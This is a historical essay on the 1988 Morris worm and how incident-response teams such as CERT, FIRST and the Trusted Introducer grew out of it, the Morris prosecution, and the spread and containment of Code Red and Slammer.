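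Eichin and Rochlis called switching off a machine's mail service a serious mistake. It did not stop the worm, which had other ways in, and it cut off sites that received their mail through that machine. But they listed complete isolation among the most effective defences, and Stoll suggested on Thursday evening that Milnet sites might want to disconnect. Disconnecting stopped new copies from coming in and a site's own copies from getting out. But the site could not receive patches either, and any copies it already had went on running. Isolation therefore made most sense for the few sites that could find their own cure. MIT's network group and Berkeley stayed connected throughout, which allowed them to exchange code on Friday morning. Some sites were still offline more than three weeks later because they doubted that their systems were secure.

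Even people who could communicate did not always know whom they were dealing with. Administrators had to install patches from strangers in the middle of the night, and a false patch could have opened a new hole. When MIT telephoned Berkeley at 5:45 a.m. on Friday, the man who answered Bostic's telephone needed convincing that he was not talking to the culprit. The callers gave him an MIT number listed in the network's user directory so that he could check, but he never called back.

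### Disputed numbers and a disputed name

Nobody counted the infected machines, and no organisation was responsible for doing so. The usual figure of 6,000 goes back to Thursday night at MIT, when a Boston television crew interviewed two of the university's computing managers. According to *With Microscope and Tweezers*, the two men said that the internet had 60,000 hosts, a figure from a talk at a technical meeting the month before. Their estimate that the worm had infected 10 percent of MIT's 2,000 hosts was "a pure guess". Reporters applied the 10 percent to the whole internet. Some explained how they had done so, but many just wrote that the worm had hit at least 6,000 machines.

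GAO doubted the figure, because other sites did not have the same proportion of vulnerable machines as MIT. It cited a Harvard researcher who had asked users over the internet and thought 1,000 to 3,000 was more accurate. Soon after the event, Spafford wrote that the worm had affected less than 5 percent of machines, which would be fewer than 3,000, but in 2003 he gave a range of 3,000 to 6,000. A report from Stanford put a figure of about 2,500 beside its claim that the worm got into most of the campus's Unix machines. If that was the number of Unix machines, Stanford alone would have had more infections than the Harvard researcher's lower limit, although such a quick report may well have been exaggerated.

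The Harvard estimate is the only one of these that came from asking many sites, so it deserves more weight than the guess at MIT. It may be too low, though, because users at sites that were still disconnected could not have answered. The worm probably infected between one thousand and a few thousand computers. The figure of 6,000 is better treated as an unconfirmed upper limit.

The cost is even less certain. The same Harvard researcher put the total at between $100,000 and $10 million. NASA's Ames Research Center reported losses of $72,500 and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory reported $100,000, mostly for staff time. Those losses total $172,500, so the lower end of the estimate must be wrong if both reports are even roughly right. The upper end is harder to test because nobody knew how many machines needed cleaning, and the staff time spent at each site probably varied a great deal.

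People also disagreed about what to call the program. Eichin and Rochlis chose "virus" because a biological virus reproduces inside a host. They ruled out the network as the host because the program had attacked individual computers, not the network itself. They also ruled out stored programs, since it had not altered any. They settled on processes, which are running programs, because the worm entered through a running service, exploited it to start a new process, and reproduced from there. They thought "worm" was a poor description because the program lacked the connected segments that a tapeworm and the Xerox programs had.

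Spafford replied that following this argument might take an advanced degree in biology, and that computer professionals needed a term they could understand easily. He misread part of the argument, writing that Eichin and Rochlis had to treat the entire internet as the host, which they had explicitly declined to do. But his test, whether a program could run independently, was easier to use. By 2003 most security specialists called the Morris program a worm.

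### What limited the damage

The worm contained no instructions to do harm. It did not delete or alter files, intercept mail or pass on the passwords it had guessed, and it did not try to gain a system manager's powers. But nobody knew this on Thursday, and many people feared it was quietly changing system files while everyone looked for a cure. To find out, programmers had to turn the captured program back into readable source code. The MIT team did most of this overnight and told a press conference at noon on Friday that the worm had not tried to destroy any data.

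Spafford compared three independent reconstructions of the worm's code and found only very minor differences. Nobody had compared copies captured at different sites, so he could not rule out a second, harmful version, though he thought it highly unlikely. The people who called the worm benign were right about its instructions, but it made machines unusable for hours. Unlike the Xerox worms, it had no emergency stop, so Morris could not have called it off. Sudduth emailed out Morris's advice, but the message was delayed.

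The main program ran on only two types of computer, so most machines on the internet were never in danger. Eichin and Rochlis concluded that variety protects a network as genetic diversity protects a population. The protection was incomplete, because the starter program also ran on some other machines and slowed them down. Spafford thought it would be a mistake to encourage incompatible systems as a defense. He argued that they would not stop a determined attacker and would leave fewer people with the knowledge to help in the next crisis. The events of that week support both views. The worm had thousands of targets because so many sites ran the same software, but for the same reason, a patch written at Berkeley could be useful at all of them.

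Personal ties among the experts mattered at least as much. On 8 November the National Computer Security Center, part of the National Security Agency, held a meeting in Baltimore to review the incident. According to Spafford, attendees concluded that people had stopped the worm so quickly almost solely because of the Unix "old-boy network". Programmers telephoned and mailed people they already knew and trusted. On Thursday morning Spafford forwarded Bostic's warning to more than 30 administrators, and his list eventually grew to more than 300. The sites that made quick progress all had the Unix source code, and universities were generally ahead of government and commercial sites.

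That help was much less useful to people outside the circle. Many administrators learned of the worm from newspapers or television. Researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory, who had no Unix expert on site, told GAO that they had received conflicting advice and struggled to decide which fix to trust. More than a month after the worm, several manufacturers had reportedly still not supplied patches for sendmail and finger, and none had taken part in the Baltimore meeting. Eichin and Rochlis thought the informal network had worked well but could not be formalised. Others at the meeting wanted a permanent centre to coordinate responses to such incidents, and DARPA soon set up the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT).

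Morris's error also helped the defenders. Berkeley and Princeton noticed the worm because their machines slowed down or crashed, and Kelty credits the excess copying with the quick discovery of the worm and the repair of the flaws it had used. If the check for other copies had worked as Morris apparently intended, the worm would have put only a light load on each machine, and the staff at Berkeley might not have noticed it on Wednesday evening.

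GAO judged that a few changes to the program could have caused widespread damage. The computer experts it consulted thought a slightly enhanced version could have erased files, or changed them for weeks without being detected. GAO did not name these experts or test the claim, but people who knew the code had the same worry. The MIT team kept its reconstruction private because it thought adding a destructive line or two would be too easy. Even the actual worm, which slowed machines to a crawl, had been on some of them for hours before anyone understood what it was.

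## Response teams, ethics statements and prosecution, 1988 to 2005

More than 75 people met on 8 November 1988 to review what the worm had done the week before. They included researchers from the universities and laboratories that had fought it, and officials from the FBI, the CIA, the armed forces and NIST. The National Computer Security Center's *Proceedings of the Virus Post-Mortem Meeting* (1988) lists eleven recommendations, which everyone present supported.

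Most of the participants' requests responded to something that had gone wrong that week. Site managers had not known where to report the worm, so the participants asked for a national coordination centre that would answer at any hour, if only by pager at night. Patches had travelled over the same network the worm was attacking, so they asked for an emergency broadcast service, a bank of telephone lines that would play recorded news and patches. Because administrators could not tell whether a patch was genuine, the participants wanted standard procedures for checking patches, and legal protection for anyone who published a fix in good faith that then did harm. They also asked for better training, a team of specialists who could assemble quickly, and new rules for backups, since a routine copy of an infected disk would have preserved the worm.

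Staff at the Defense Communications Agency, which housed Milnet's monitoring centre, could not pick out the worm because its spread looked like ordinary host activity. Nobody telephoned them about it until early Thursday morning.

The participants also wanted the government to stay on good terms with the old-boy network of Unix experts. This was hard to reconcile with a national centre, which would have to serve thousands of administrators who knew none of those experts. The law added a further complication because it made NIST responsible for the security of unclassified systems and the National Security Agency responsible for classified ones, and the recommendations concerned both.

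### A prototype in Pittsburgh

Senior defence officials held a second review on 14 November. According to the Department of Defense's *Summary Report of the Executive After Action Assessment Team* (1988), the department had escaped a major catastrophe thanks to a few talented people and the particular nature of the worm. The officials wanted a national centre that was staffed day and night and could confirm where a patch came from and reach senior decision-makers. NIST and the National Computer Security Center were to design it, using as a model a smaller project that DARPA was starting at the Software Engineering Institute, a federally funded research centre at Carnegie Mellon University.

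That smaller project was CERT, the first response team. Such teams receive reports of security incidents, warn others and coordinate repair. GAO dates CERT's creation to mid-November. *Trusting Infrastructure* (Slayton and Clarke, 2020), a history of response teams from 1989 to 2005, gives the fullest account of what came next. DARPA and the institute had only "a handshake agreement" when they put Richard Pethia, a manager at the institute, in charge. The Defense Department announced CERT on 6 December 1988, and the first call came that night. By the end of the first week, Pethia had found four colleagues to work on it part-time.

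CERT's stated mission was to be "a reliable, trusted, 24 hour, single point of contact for computer emergencies". Its staff took turns covering the telephone and email around the clock, but most of the people who could analyse a problem worked ordinary hours. Some of the original staff had no experience of computer security. Mark Zajicek, an engineer, wrote down what callers told him and passed it to colleagues with the right knowledge. Pethia's administrative assistant, Georgia Killcrece, saw how this worked, decided she could do it too, and later became a leader in helping other teams start.

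By June 1989, according to GAO, the coordination centre had five people, and more than 100 specialists had agreed to be on call. CERT depended on outside experts much as the sites had in November 1988, but it gave people who didn't know those experts a number to ring. That was a real improvement for a place like Los Alamos, which had struggled to decide whose patch to trust. CERT was still much less than the national command centre some officials had in mind.

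CERT was supposed to coordinate the response to emergencies, collect information about flaws and repairs, and encourage sites to take precautions. It could only make recommendations, and its officials knew they would have to earn a reputation before people acted on them. DARPA expected to fund it for perhaps three to five years, until users saw its value and someone else took over.

### What a team could not order

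Break-ins at the end of 1988 had already shown that advice alone could not keep sites secure. In November and December, intruders entered several sites through a flaw in a Unix program for transferring files, although Berkeley had sent out a patch in October. Managers at Mitre Corporation, a research contractor, had installed the patch on many of their computers but not on the one that the intruders entered. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory had patched its machines that ran Berkeley's Unix. Its other machines came from a manufacturer that had not yet released a patch, and without the source code the laboratory could not fix them itself. The intruders also left hidden ways to get back in after the flaw was fixed.

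A response team could have warned both sites, but it could not have made Mitre check its last machine or made the manufacturer hurry. Both failures came from the old arrangement in which owners repaired their own machines, which CERT did not change.

GAO recommended that the President's science adviser coordinate the creation of a group to take charge of security across the whole internet, with members from the agencies that funded the research networks. The group would set policy, including a policy on repairing flaws, and keep the response teams from duplicating one another's work. GAO thought a body representing half a million users could settle such questions better than individual sites and networks acting alone.

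The agencies instead built a collection of teams. The Department of Energy started one at Livermore in February 1989, and NASA and the armed forces soon had their own. This fit CERT's charter, which had always provided for a separate team for each network because networks differed in their software and rules. Specialists were responsible for systems they understood, but nobody was responsible for security across all of them. GAO's group might not have solved the problem at Livermore either, because GAO asked it to find ways to involve software manufacturers but did not propose giving it the power to compel them.

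### A worm on another network

The first serious test of cooperation came on DECnet, a family of networks that did not use the internet's protocols. A worm had already appeared there in December 1988, the month CERT opened. In July and August 1989, CERT and NIST held a workshop on handling incidents, for which 79 people registered. A few months later another worm, named WANK for Worms Against Nuclear Killers, infected DECnet computers around the world.

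Scientists at several sites analyzed the worm separately, as their colleagues had done in 1988. Each group made small mistakes, so they did not realize that they were all looking at the same worm. Responders later said that they would have moved faster with a way to share information "among trusted individuals". Several response teams existed by then, so a shortage of teams did not cause the delay.

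In 1990 CERT and ten other teams formed an alliance to improve coordination. They first called it the CERT System, and renamed it the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) in 1992, partly because the old name suggested that everything revolved around Pittsburgh. The membership was largely American. Nine of the eleven founders were US government agencies, and when NIST announced FIRST in March 1993, only 5 of its 21 teams were from outside the United States, all of them European.

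Many intruders were abroad, which gave the Americans a practical reason to want partners there. In 1991 two people in Denmark tried to get into NASA's computers. NASA contacted CERT and the Danish centre that ran the academic network. The centre identified the pair with help from CERT and the police, and the two were caught. A Danish team formed that summer and later joined FIRST. The case is good evidence that a known contact in the right country could help, especially compared with Stoll's long search for anyone who would take responsibility for his intruder. But NASA already knew whom to call, and it was dealing with two people working by hand.

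A year later, intruders used computers at three Australian universities to attack American and European government sites. NASA subsidised Australia's network connection, so the universities risked losing research funding if the attacks continued. They worked closely together to stop them, and applied to the government for money to set up a permanent team. The government refused, but they started the team anyway in March 1993.

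### The morning of 4 May 2000

The clearest measurement of how well warnings traveled once these teams existed comes from ILOVEYOU, a program that spread by email in May 2000. It usually arrived from someone the recipient knew. When the recipient opened the attachment, it mailed itself to everyone in their address books, much as the Christmas greeting of 1987 had done. It also overwrote picture, video and music files. GAO described it as both a virus and a worm, but like the greeting it could not run on its own.

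Jack Brock, who had directed GAO's study of the Morris worm, told a Senate subcommittee two weeks later how the US government had responded. According to *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (Brock, 2000), a warning centre run by the financial industry alerted its members at about 3 a.m. Eastern time. At 5:45 a.m., someone in private industry notified the National Infrastructure Protection Center, the FBI office responsible for issuing such warnings. Its staff spent two hours trying to confirm the report, then at 7:45 notified the response team for federal agencies, which began telephoning and faxing officials. The FBI centre posted a short notice on its website at 11 a.m. and advice on what to do at 10 p.m.

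GAO asked 20 agencies how they had first heard of the outbreak. Twelve had learned from their own users, three from software suppliers, two from the news, one from colleagues in Europe, and only two from the federal response team. Thirteen of the 20 suffered widespread infection. The other seven avoided this largely because they used different email software, not because they were warned in time.

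The centre had reason to be selective about warnings, which partly explains the two-hour delay. The antivirus industry was identifying 20 to 30 new viruses a day, most of them relatively harmless or already handled by existing software, and people would soon have ignored a centre that issued a warning for every one. The centre had also issued a useful warning in December 1999, two months before an attack disrupted Yahoo and eBay, and had offered a program that searched computers for the attackers' software. It had weeks to prepare for that attack, but ILOVEYOU spread across Asia and Europe while most Americans were asleep.

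Some of the problems were much more basic and would have been familiar to participants at the 1988 meeting. Defense staff had to telephone each part of their department separately because they had no way to hold a conference call. NASA had trouble sending warnings when its email failed, and it rarely tested its backup channels. Several agencies set their mail systems to block messages containing "ILOVEYOU", which also blocked warnings about the worm. Brock also found that the Customs Service had received an early alert from an Air Force team but had not passed it to the rest of the Treasury.

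Early warning helped where it arrived. At 7:46 a.m. a supplier alerted the Federal Emergency Management Agency, which limited what could pass through its defences until it could update its antivirus software. Brock also reported that few people at the Commerce and Justice departments ran the attachment, because staff there were suspicious of unexpected mail. The departments credited their training programmes, but nobody had compared them with similar offices that had no training.

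### Trust between teams that had never met

Teams in different countries, unlike the agencies in Brock's account, did not share a government, and they had to decide whether to trust each other. Slayton and Clarke treat this problem as central to building a worldwide response. A team that reports an attack may have to reveal which of its computers are vulnerable, and a patch it accepts from another team may be harmful. Early responders handled this by getting to know one another. Klaus-Peter Kossakowski, who helped set up the German academic team, met Barbara Fraser of CERT at a conference in Amsterdam in July 1993 and again at a FIRST meeting the next month. She soon vouched for his team, which helped it join FIRST.

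Joining FIRST required a nomination from a member and approval by two-thirds of its steering committee. Candidates also had to describe whom they served, how they worked and how they would communicate securely. This was manageable with 21 members, but by September 1996 there were 59, of which 23 were commercial. A company might hesitate to help a competitor, or might have promised its customers secrecy. It also became harder for members to meet everyone else. In 1997 a FIRST task force warned that keeping trust in a more open organisation would be "a major challenge". FIRST also still lacked members in much of the world. The first teams from Japan and Korea joined in 1998, from South America in 2002 and from Africa in 2010.

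The responders divided trust into smaller questions that strangers could check, such as whether a message really came from the team named on it. In the early 1990s, a program called Pretty Good Privacy made strong encryption widely available. Each user has a public key, which others can use to send secret messages and to check the user's signature. At the 1996 FIRST conference, members met to confirm and sign one another's keys, and by 1998 every team applying to join had to supply a key. This addressed part of the problem raised at the 1988 meeting, since a signature can show who sent a patch, but not whether the patch is any good.

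Administrators also needed to know what a team would do with a report. Forty-one people discussed this in Toronto in July 1994 at a meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, the body that develops internet standards. The resulting working group published its guidance in June 1998 as RFC 2350, *Expectations for Computer Security Incident Response*. The group asked each team to state publicly whom it served, which organisation it belonged to, what authority it had, what kinds of incident it handled and how to contact it securely. An administrator could then find the right team and know what to expect from it without having met anyone there.

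A response team can publish excellent rules and still ignore them. When the Melissa virus spread around the world in March 1999, CERT received calls from as far away as Qatar and New Zealand. FIRST asked its members how the virus had affected them, and collecting and summarizing the replies took almost four days. Kossakowski recalled that most of the global map was blank.

European teams tried a central coordinator, EuroCERT, from 1997. Some felt that it was imposed from above and competed with their own work. The teams also disagreed about whether it should investigate incidents or just pass on messages. It closed in September 1999. About a week later, representatives of several teams met in Amsterdam and agreed that their needs were too different for a permanent centre, but that they needed a way to vet newcomers.

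Kossakowski and Don Stikvoort, a founder of the Dutch academic team, designed a service called the Trusted Introducer. It began in September 2000 with two levels. A listed team was one that the others recognised as genuine. An accredited team had paid the service to check that it followed agreed good practice, and then paid an annual fee. By the end of 2001 there were 55 listed teams and 8 accredited ones. By 2006 there were 92 listed and 48 accredited.

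Personal acquaintance still mattered after the checks were introduced. The only bid to run the service came jointly from Kossakowski's and Stikvoort's own companies, which were still running it in 2020. Newcomers no longer had to know every other team, but everyone had to have confidence in these two well-known men. Stikvoort himself saw accreditation as a precondition for trust, which he thought people still had to build face to face. When the Europeans started two-day training courses in 2002, participants asked for more time to get to know one another, and the organisers added a social event on the Friday night.

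Asian teams formed their own alliance in 2003 and adopted a cheaper system, in which a committee vetted applicants mostly from documents. In 2004, Chinese, Japanese and Korean response teams and internet providers held the first international joint drill, when nationalist hackers in China and Korea often attacked Japanese sites. Ten teams took part in 2005 and fifteen in 2006. A drill lets teams find a wrong telephone number or a misunderstood request before an emergency, and these teams also had to work across different languages and writing systems.

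Responders had the least success in getting computers to exchange the reports. Teams described incidents differently, so two of them could report the same problem without realising it, as happened with WANK. In 2000 a European group began work on a common format that machines could read. Contributors added so many features that Stikvoort joked it could describe things unrelated to security incidents. In practice two teams could use it only after agreeing in detail how each would fill it in, and the Europeans eventually lost patience with it. The format became an internet standard in December 2007, but most sharing remained fairly slow and dependent on trust between partners.

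CERT took its first call in December 1988. RFC 2350 came nine and a half years later, European accreditation almost twelve years later, and the first international drill more than fifteen years later. The numbers of members, accredited teams and participants show that people adopted these measures, but not that the measures stopped attacks sooner. Slayton and Clarke relied heavily on published records and interviews with seventeen early leaders, who could explain why they built the system but were less able to judge it impartially. They give no later figure to compare with the four days it took to survey the damage from Melissa. They conclude that these arrangements partly replaced personal trust, and that many stayed regional because they had grown out of regional friendships, institutions and needs. The evidence supports this modest conclusion better than any claim that the world now had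 a working warning system.

### Who was to blame

People had also been arguing about responsibility since 1988. Denning (1989) wrote that the public reaction to the worm turned into a demand for awareness and accountability among users. Cornell appointed a commission of six, led by its vice-president for information technologies, to find out what its student, Morris, had done. *Cornell Panel Concludes Morris Responsible For Computer Worm* (Meredith, 1989), an article in the university's newspaper, reported the commission's conclusion that Morris had worked alone. The commission called the release of the worm "a juvenile act that ignored the clear potential consequences" and found that he had shown "reckless disregard" for the probable consequences.

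The commission rejected the idea that Morris had done computing a favour. Experts already knew that Unix had many security flaws, it said, and exploiting them took neither genius nor heroism. If the worm made people more careful, that was an accident, and society does not excuse burglary because it makes people think about locks. The comparison is a good reply to the claim that Morris deserved thanks, but a weaker account of his motives, which the commission had little means of knowing. Morris refused an interview on his lawyer's advice, and the commission could not reach Paul Graham, a Harvard friend who had asked him by email a week before the release for news of "the brilliant project". Its members worked mainly from Morris's computer files, telephone records and other documents.

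The commission was more forgiving about Morris's silence before the release. He had found flaws and not reported them, but the commission found it hard to fault him because universities and manufacturers were themselves divided over whether people should report such flaws, and nobody had given him clear rules. It also had the impression that many computer scientists wanted Morris disciplined without having his career ruined, though it admitted that this did not come from a systematic poll. The Los Angeles Times' *Panel Gives Report on Computer Prank* summed up the commission's view of the worm as neither the work of a genius nor the act of a criminal.

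Computer scientists were bitterly divided over Morris, according to the New York Times' *Grand Jury Indicts Student For Crippling Nationwide Computer Network* (1989). Some wanted to make an example of him, while others thought he had usefully exposed lax security. Reynolds (1989), in *The Helminthiasis of the Internet*, a retrospective for the network's engineers, reported that people also disagreed about whether the worm had escaped during a test or Morris had released it on purpose to embarrass a complacent profession. Both sides of that disagreement agreed that neither explanation excused the worm.

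Reynolds also asked why nobody had repaired the flaws in sendmail and finger everywhere, when so many people knew about them. Officials at one large manufacturer told GAO that they sold several types of computer, each with several versions of Unix, so each repair required about twelve patches. They said they had to test each patch for new flaws, did not know who all their customers were, and could spend millions of dollars on a mailing to thousands of users. The difficulty of distributing repairs doesn't explain why manufacturers had shipped known flaws. Slayton and Clarke suggest that because buyers cannot easily judge how secure a computer is, its maker gains little by spending money on security.

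In January 1989 the Internet Activities Board, the technical group that oversaw the internet's development, appealed to users in *Ethics and the Internet* (RFC 1087). The board called access to the internet "a privilege" and condemned as unethical any deliberate attempt to gain unauthorised access, disrupt the network, waste its resources, destroy information or invade users' privacy.

The board took this list from an advisory panel of the National Science Foundation, whose version of 30 November 1988 had covered harm done "purposefully or through negligence". The board's list covered only what people did on purpose, although a later passage called negligence in internet-wide experiments irresponsible and unacceptable. That passage fitted Morris's case closely if he had expected his worm to go unnoticed. The board also promised to look for technical protections, but it feared that they would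 be expensive and would impede the free flow of information. It concluded that the health of the internet was ultimately up to its users, and it told them they had a duty to behave like colleagues, as the designers had once assumed they would.

There is no good evidence that such statements changed anyone's behaviour. MIT had published rules on the responsible use of computers two or three years before the worm, but they did not bind a student at Cornell, who, according to the appeal court, released the worm from an MIT machine. At the end of 1989, Reynolds noted that security breaches were reportedly continuing, and wanted the community to enforce its ethical standards as well as publish them. The statements probably helped universities that wanted to discipline their own members, since the Cornell commission had complained of the lack of clear guidance. They could do little about intruders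 who did not belong to a university.

### *United States v. Morris*

In the spring of 1989 it was unclear whether Morris had committed a federal crime. GAO found no federal law written for worms or viruses, and no federal prosecution of anyone for spreading one. The closest law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, did not define "access" or say what it meant to prevent the authorised use of a computer. GAO was unsure whether the Act covered a program that only slowed a machine down, or one that arrived by email, which anyone was allowed to send. It also worried that juries would not understand the evidence.

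A grand jury indicted Morris in July 1989, and a jury convicted him the next year. His appeal concerned a part of the act that applied to anyone who "intentionally accesses a Federal interest computer without authorization" and thereby damages information or prevents its authorised use, causing losses of at least $1,000 within a year. Federal interest computers included those used by the government or banks, and any computers in different states used together in an offence.

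Morris argued that "intentionally" applied to the whole provision. The government would then have had to prove that he meant both to enter other people's computers and to stop them from working. The argument was serious because he had tried to make the worm inconspicuous. According to the Second Circuit's *United States v. Morris* (1991), he had designed it to use little computing time and had counted on machines being restarted every week or two, which would clear out old copies.

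The judges found the wording less clear than the government claimed, and did not think that a comma after "authorization" settled the matter. They looked instead at how Congress had changed the law. The 1984 version put "knowingly" before both the part about access and the part about damage. In 1986 Congress replaced it with "intentionally", a stricter test, and used the new word only before the part about access. According to congressional reports, the stricter test was meant to protect people who got into someone else's files by mistake. The judges concluded that the government had to prove that Morris intended to gain unauthorised access, but not that he intended any damage.

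Morris replied that other parts of the act mentioned intent twice only because they used a different test for each half, so a single mention could cover both halves when the test was the same. The judges called this plausible, but noted that the 1984 version had used the same word twice. He could also cite a House committee report that described the new offence as "malicious damage", which suggests an intention to do harm. The judges dismissed such phrases as isolated. Their reading fits the history of the text well, though the committee's words show that a different reading was not absurd.

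He also argued that he had, at worst, gone beyond access he already had. He had accounts at Cornell, Harvard and Berkeley, and like any user he could send mail to other computers and ask them about their users. The Second Circuit replied that he had instead used flaws in the mail and finger programs to get into computers where he had no account, and that his worm had guessed passwords to get into others. Permission to use some computers on a network did not give him permission to use the rest. The ruling answered much of GAO's doubt about programs that enter through a service open to everyone, though the judges said the line might be less clear in another case.

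The Second Circuit upheld Morris's conviction on 7 March 1991. He did not go to prison. The trial judge had fined him $10,050, put him on probation for three years, and ordered him to do 400 hours of community service and pay for his own supervision. The court put the cost of dealing with the worm at between $200 and more than $53,000 per site, and the higher figure is more than five times his fine.

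The court's account also suggests that both sides of the dispute over Morris's motives were partly right. He released the worm deliberately, to demonstrate that security was inadequate, but he did not expect it to cripple the machines it entered. After the ruling, anyone who meant to break in was legally responsible for the damage, even if a programming mistake caused it.

The case showed that prosecutors could use the 1986 act against a worm's author, and that a jury could follow the evidence. It is much harder to establish whether the case discouraged anyone else, since people who decided against writing a worm would have left no record. WANK appeared within months of Morris's indictment, but investigators suspected that it came from Australia, where an American prosecution may not have worried its author much. The conviction did nothing to make manufacturers repair their software sooner,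 because the provision Morris was convicted under applied only to people who broke in.

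## Worms faster than any human response, 2001 to 2004

Worms became much faster between 2001 and 2004, while response teams in Europe and Asia were still working out how to vet one another. Programmers at Berkeley, MIT and Purdue had fought the Morris worm while it was still spreading, but the new worms took hours or minutes to reach almost every machine they could infect, and one finished spreading before anyone began to block it.

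### How an outbreak grows

A worm spreads through vulnerable computers much as a disease spreads through people without immunity, and researchers describe both with the same equation. Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, fitted it to a worm called Code Red:

da/dt = K a (1 − a)

Here a is the share of vulnerable computers that the worm has infected, and da/dt is how fast that share is growing at time t. K is the number of computers that one infected computer infects per hour (or per minute) at the start, when almost all the others are still clean. The last factor, 1 − a, is the share still clean. It slows the spread later, because more of the vulnerable computers the worm finds are already infected.

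Suppose K is 2 per hour. When the worm has infected 1 percent of the vulnerable computers, the share grows by about 2 percentage points an hour. At 50 percent it grows by 50 points an hour, and at 99 percent the rate is back to about 2. The outbreak therefore starts slowly, becomes very steep and then levels off. The doubling time, which is how long the number of infected computers takes to double early in an outbreak, is about 0.69 divided by K, or about 21 minutes in this example.

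Code Red and several of its successors tried internet addresses at random. K depended on how many addresses an infected computer tried per second, and on how many of the roughly 4.3 billion possible addresses belonged to vulnerable computers. The equation describes an average outbreak, but the course of an actual one also depends heavily on luck in the first few minutes. In *Internet Quarantine*, Moore, Shannon and colleagues simulated a worm like Code Red. It infected 55 percent of vulnerable computers in four hours on average, but more than 80 percent in the fastest 5 percent of runs.

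### Code Red, July 2001

The security company eEye announced a flaw in Microsoft's web server software on 18 June 2001, and Microsoft released a patch eight days later. The first version of Code Red appeared on 12 July and spread slowly. Its random number generator always started from the same values, so every copy tried the same addresses in the same order. On 19 July a version without this mistake began to spread. Moore, Shannon and claffy, in *Code-Red*, found that it infected more than 359,000 addresses in less than 14 hours, with a peak of more than 2,000 a minute.

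This figure is much more reliable than the guesses about the Morris worm because researchers had a way to count infections. The three worked at CAIDA, an internet measurement group in San Diego, and were recording traffic to a nearly empty block that made up 1/256 of all internet addresses. Few people had a legitimate reason to contact those addresses, but a worm choosing at random would hit one about once in 256 tries. Code Red made about 11 tries a second, so a newly infected computer would usually show up within a minute. The researchers counted an address as infected if it contacted at least two nonexistent machines during the day, which helped exclude stray traffic from attacks that use false addresses.

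The count is still imperfect. Near the peak, a filter on a campus router cut off the main monitor, and the researchers had to rely on samples from the router. They also counted addresses rather than computers, and many providers gave a computer a new address from time to time. Over two weeks in August they saw 2 million infected addresses, but never more than 143,000 in any ten-minute period. In other places several computers shared one address, which made the count too low. Changing addresses distort a one-day count much less, so 359,000 is a reasonable estimate for 19 July.

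### Slammer, January 2003

Slammer began spreading shortly before 05:30 UTC on Saturday, 25 January 2003, through a flaw in Microsoft's database software. Microsoft had released a patch about six months earlier. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that the number of infected computers doubled every 8.5 seconds during the first minute, compared with every 37 minutes for Code Red. Within ten minutes Slammer had infected more than 90 percent of the vulnerable computers.

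Both worms chose addresses at random, but Code Red had to wait for an answer from each address it tried. Slammer fit in a single message that needed no answer, so an infected computer could send copies as fast as its connection allowed. Early in the outbreak, each infected computer sent an average of about 4,000 copies a second.

Code Red doubled every 37 minutes. Starting from one computer, it would need a little over 18 doublings, or about 11 hours, to reach 359,000. Slammer doubled every 8.5 seconds, so from one computer it would need a little over 16 doublings, or a little over two minutes, to reach 75,000, which is roughly the number of its known victims.

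The real Slammer took longer because its copies competed with one another for network capacity. After about three minutes they were sending more than 55 million messages a second, and large parts of the network could carry no more. As in any outbreak, the spread also slowed because the last uninfected computers were the hardest to find by chance.

Both published doubling times seem to be somewhat too long. Moore and colleagues treat 7 new infections a minute as doubling every 8.5 seconds, but that is the time one infected computer takes to infect another. New victims start infecting others at once, so by the equation the total doubles in about 6 seconds. The Code Red figure probably contains the same error, since the worm's measured growth fits a K of about 1.6 per hour, which means doubling every 26 minutes. With these corrections, the two calculations give about 8 hours and a little over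 a minute and a half. Slammer is still about 260 times as fast.

Slammer's victims were harder to count than Code Red's. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports 74,856 infected addresses in the first 30 minutes as a lower limit. Mistakes in the worm's random number generator confined each copy to part of the address space, so some copies never tried an address that anyone was monitoring. The best data on the first minutes came from an unused network at the University of Wisconsin, where recording failed for a time after 2 minutes and 40 seconds. The early growth rate is therefore more certain than exactly how the worm spread over the next few minutes.

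Like the Morris worm, Slammer did its damage by overloading machines and networks, and contained no instructions to destroy anything. Airlines cancelled flights, and some of Bank of America's cash machines stopped working. In Bellevue, Washington, the terminals that staff used to enter emergency calls failed.

Many sites began to block Slammer's messages within an hour, which was fast by the standards of 1988. This relieved the networks but did nothing to limit the spread, because almost all the vulnerable computers were already infected. In 1988, Berkeley's first advice came about 13 hours after the release of the Morris worm, and the full patches came more than a day after the release. With the same 13-hour delay, advice would have reached Code Red's victims in the last hour of the outbreak, and Slammer's victims more than 12 hours after almost all the vulnerable computers were infected.

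Staniford and colleagues had warned that a worm could attack most of its targets in well under an hour, possibly in less than 15 minutes. In a column two weeks after Slammer, Bradner (2003) pointed out that even this estimate had been too conservative. Moore and colleagues saw "no conceivable way" for administrators to respond to threats this fast, and called for automatic defences.

### How fast a filter would have to act

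*Internet Quarantine*, also published in 2003, tested how good such defences would need to be. Moore and colleagues simulated a worm spreading among 360,000 vulnerable computers, with each infected computer trying 10 addresses a second. They compared blacklisting, in which everyone ignores all traffic from addresses known to be infected, with content filtering, in which everyone blocks any message containing a recognizable piece of the worm. They judged success by the share of vulnerable computers infected after 24 hours. They used results near the worst of at least 100 runs instead of the average, because a defence designed for the average outcome would fail regularly.

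If every computer on the internet took part, blacklisting held infections to 1 percent only when each infected computer was blacklisted within 20 minutes of its infection. This is because an infected computer making 10 tries a second, with 360,000 targets among 4.3 billion addresses, takes about 20 minutes to find a victim. If everyone starts ignoring it sooner, it infects fewer than one other computer on average, and the outbreak dies out. With content filtering, the response could take two hours, because one captured copy is enough to block all the others.

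Filtering has to begin sooner against faster worms, within about two minutes for one that makes 1,000 tries a second. Slammer made about 4,000 tries a second, but it had only about a fifth as many targets as the simulated worm, so its speed corresponds to roughly 830 tries a second in the simulation. Every network in the world would have needed to recognize Slammer and start blocking it within about two minutes.

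Containing a worm required wide coverage as well as a fast response. When the customers of three-quarters of all networks filtered their traffic after two hours, the simulated Code Red still infected over a quarter of its targets. Filtering by the 40 best-connected networks held it below 5 percent, because most traffic passes through them. But when the worm made 100 infection attempts a second, it reached at least 18 percent of its targets even if the 100 best-connected networks all began filtering in less than a second. Those networks covered 99.7 percent of the paths between networks and 98.9 percent of the paths between vulnerable computers, but the worm could still spread through the rest.

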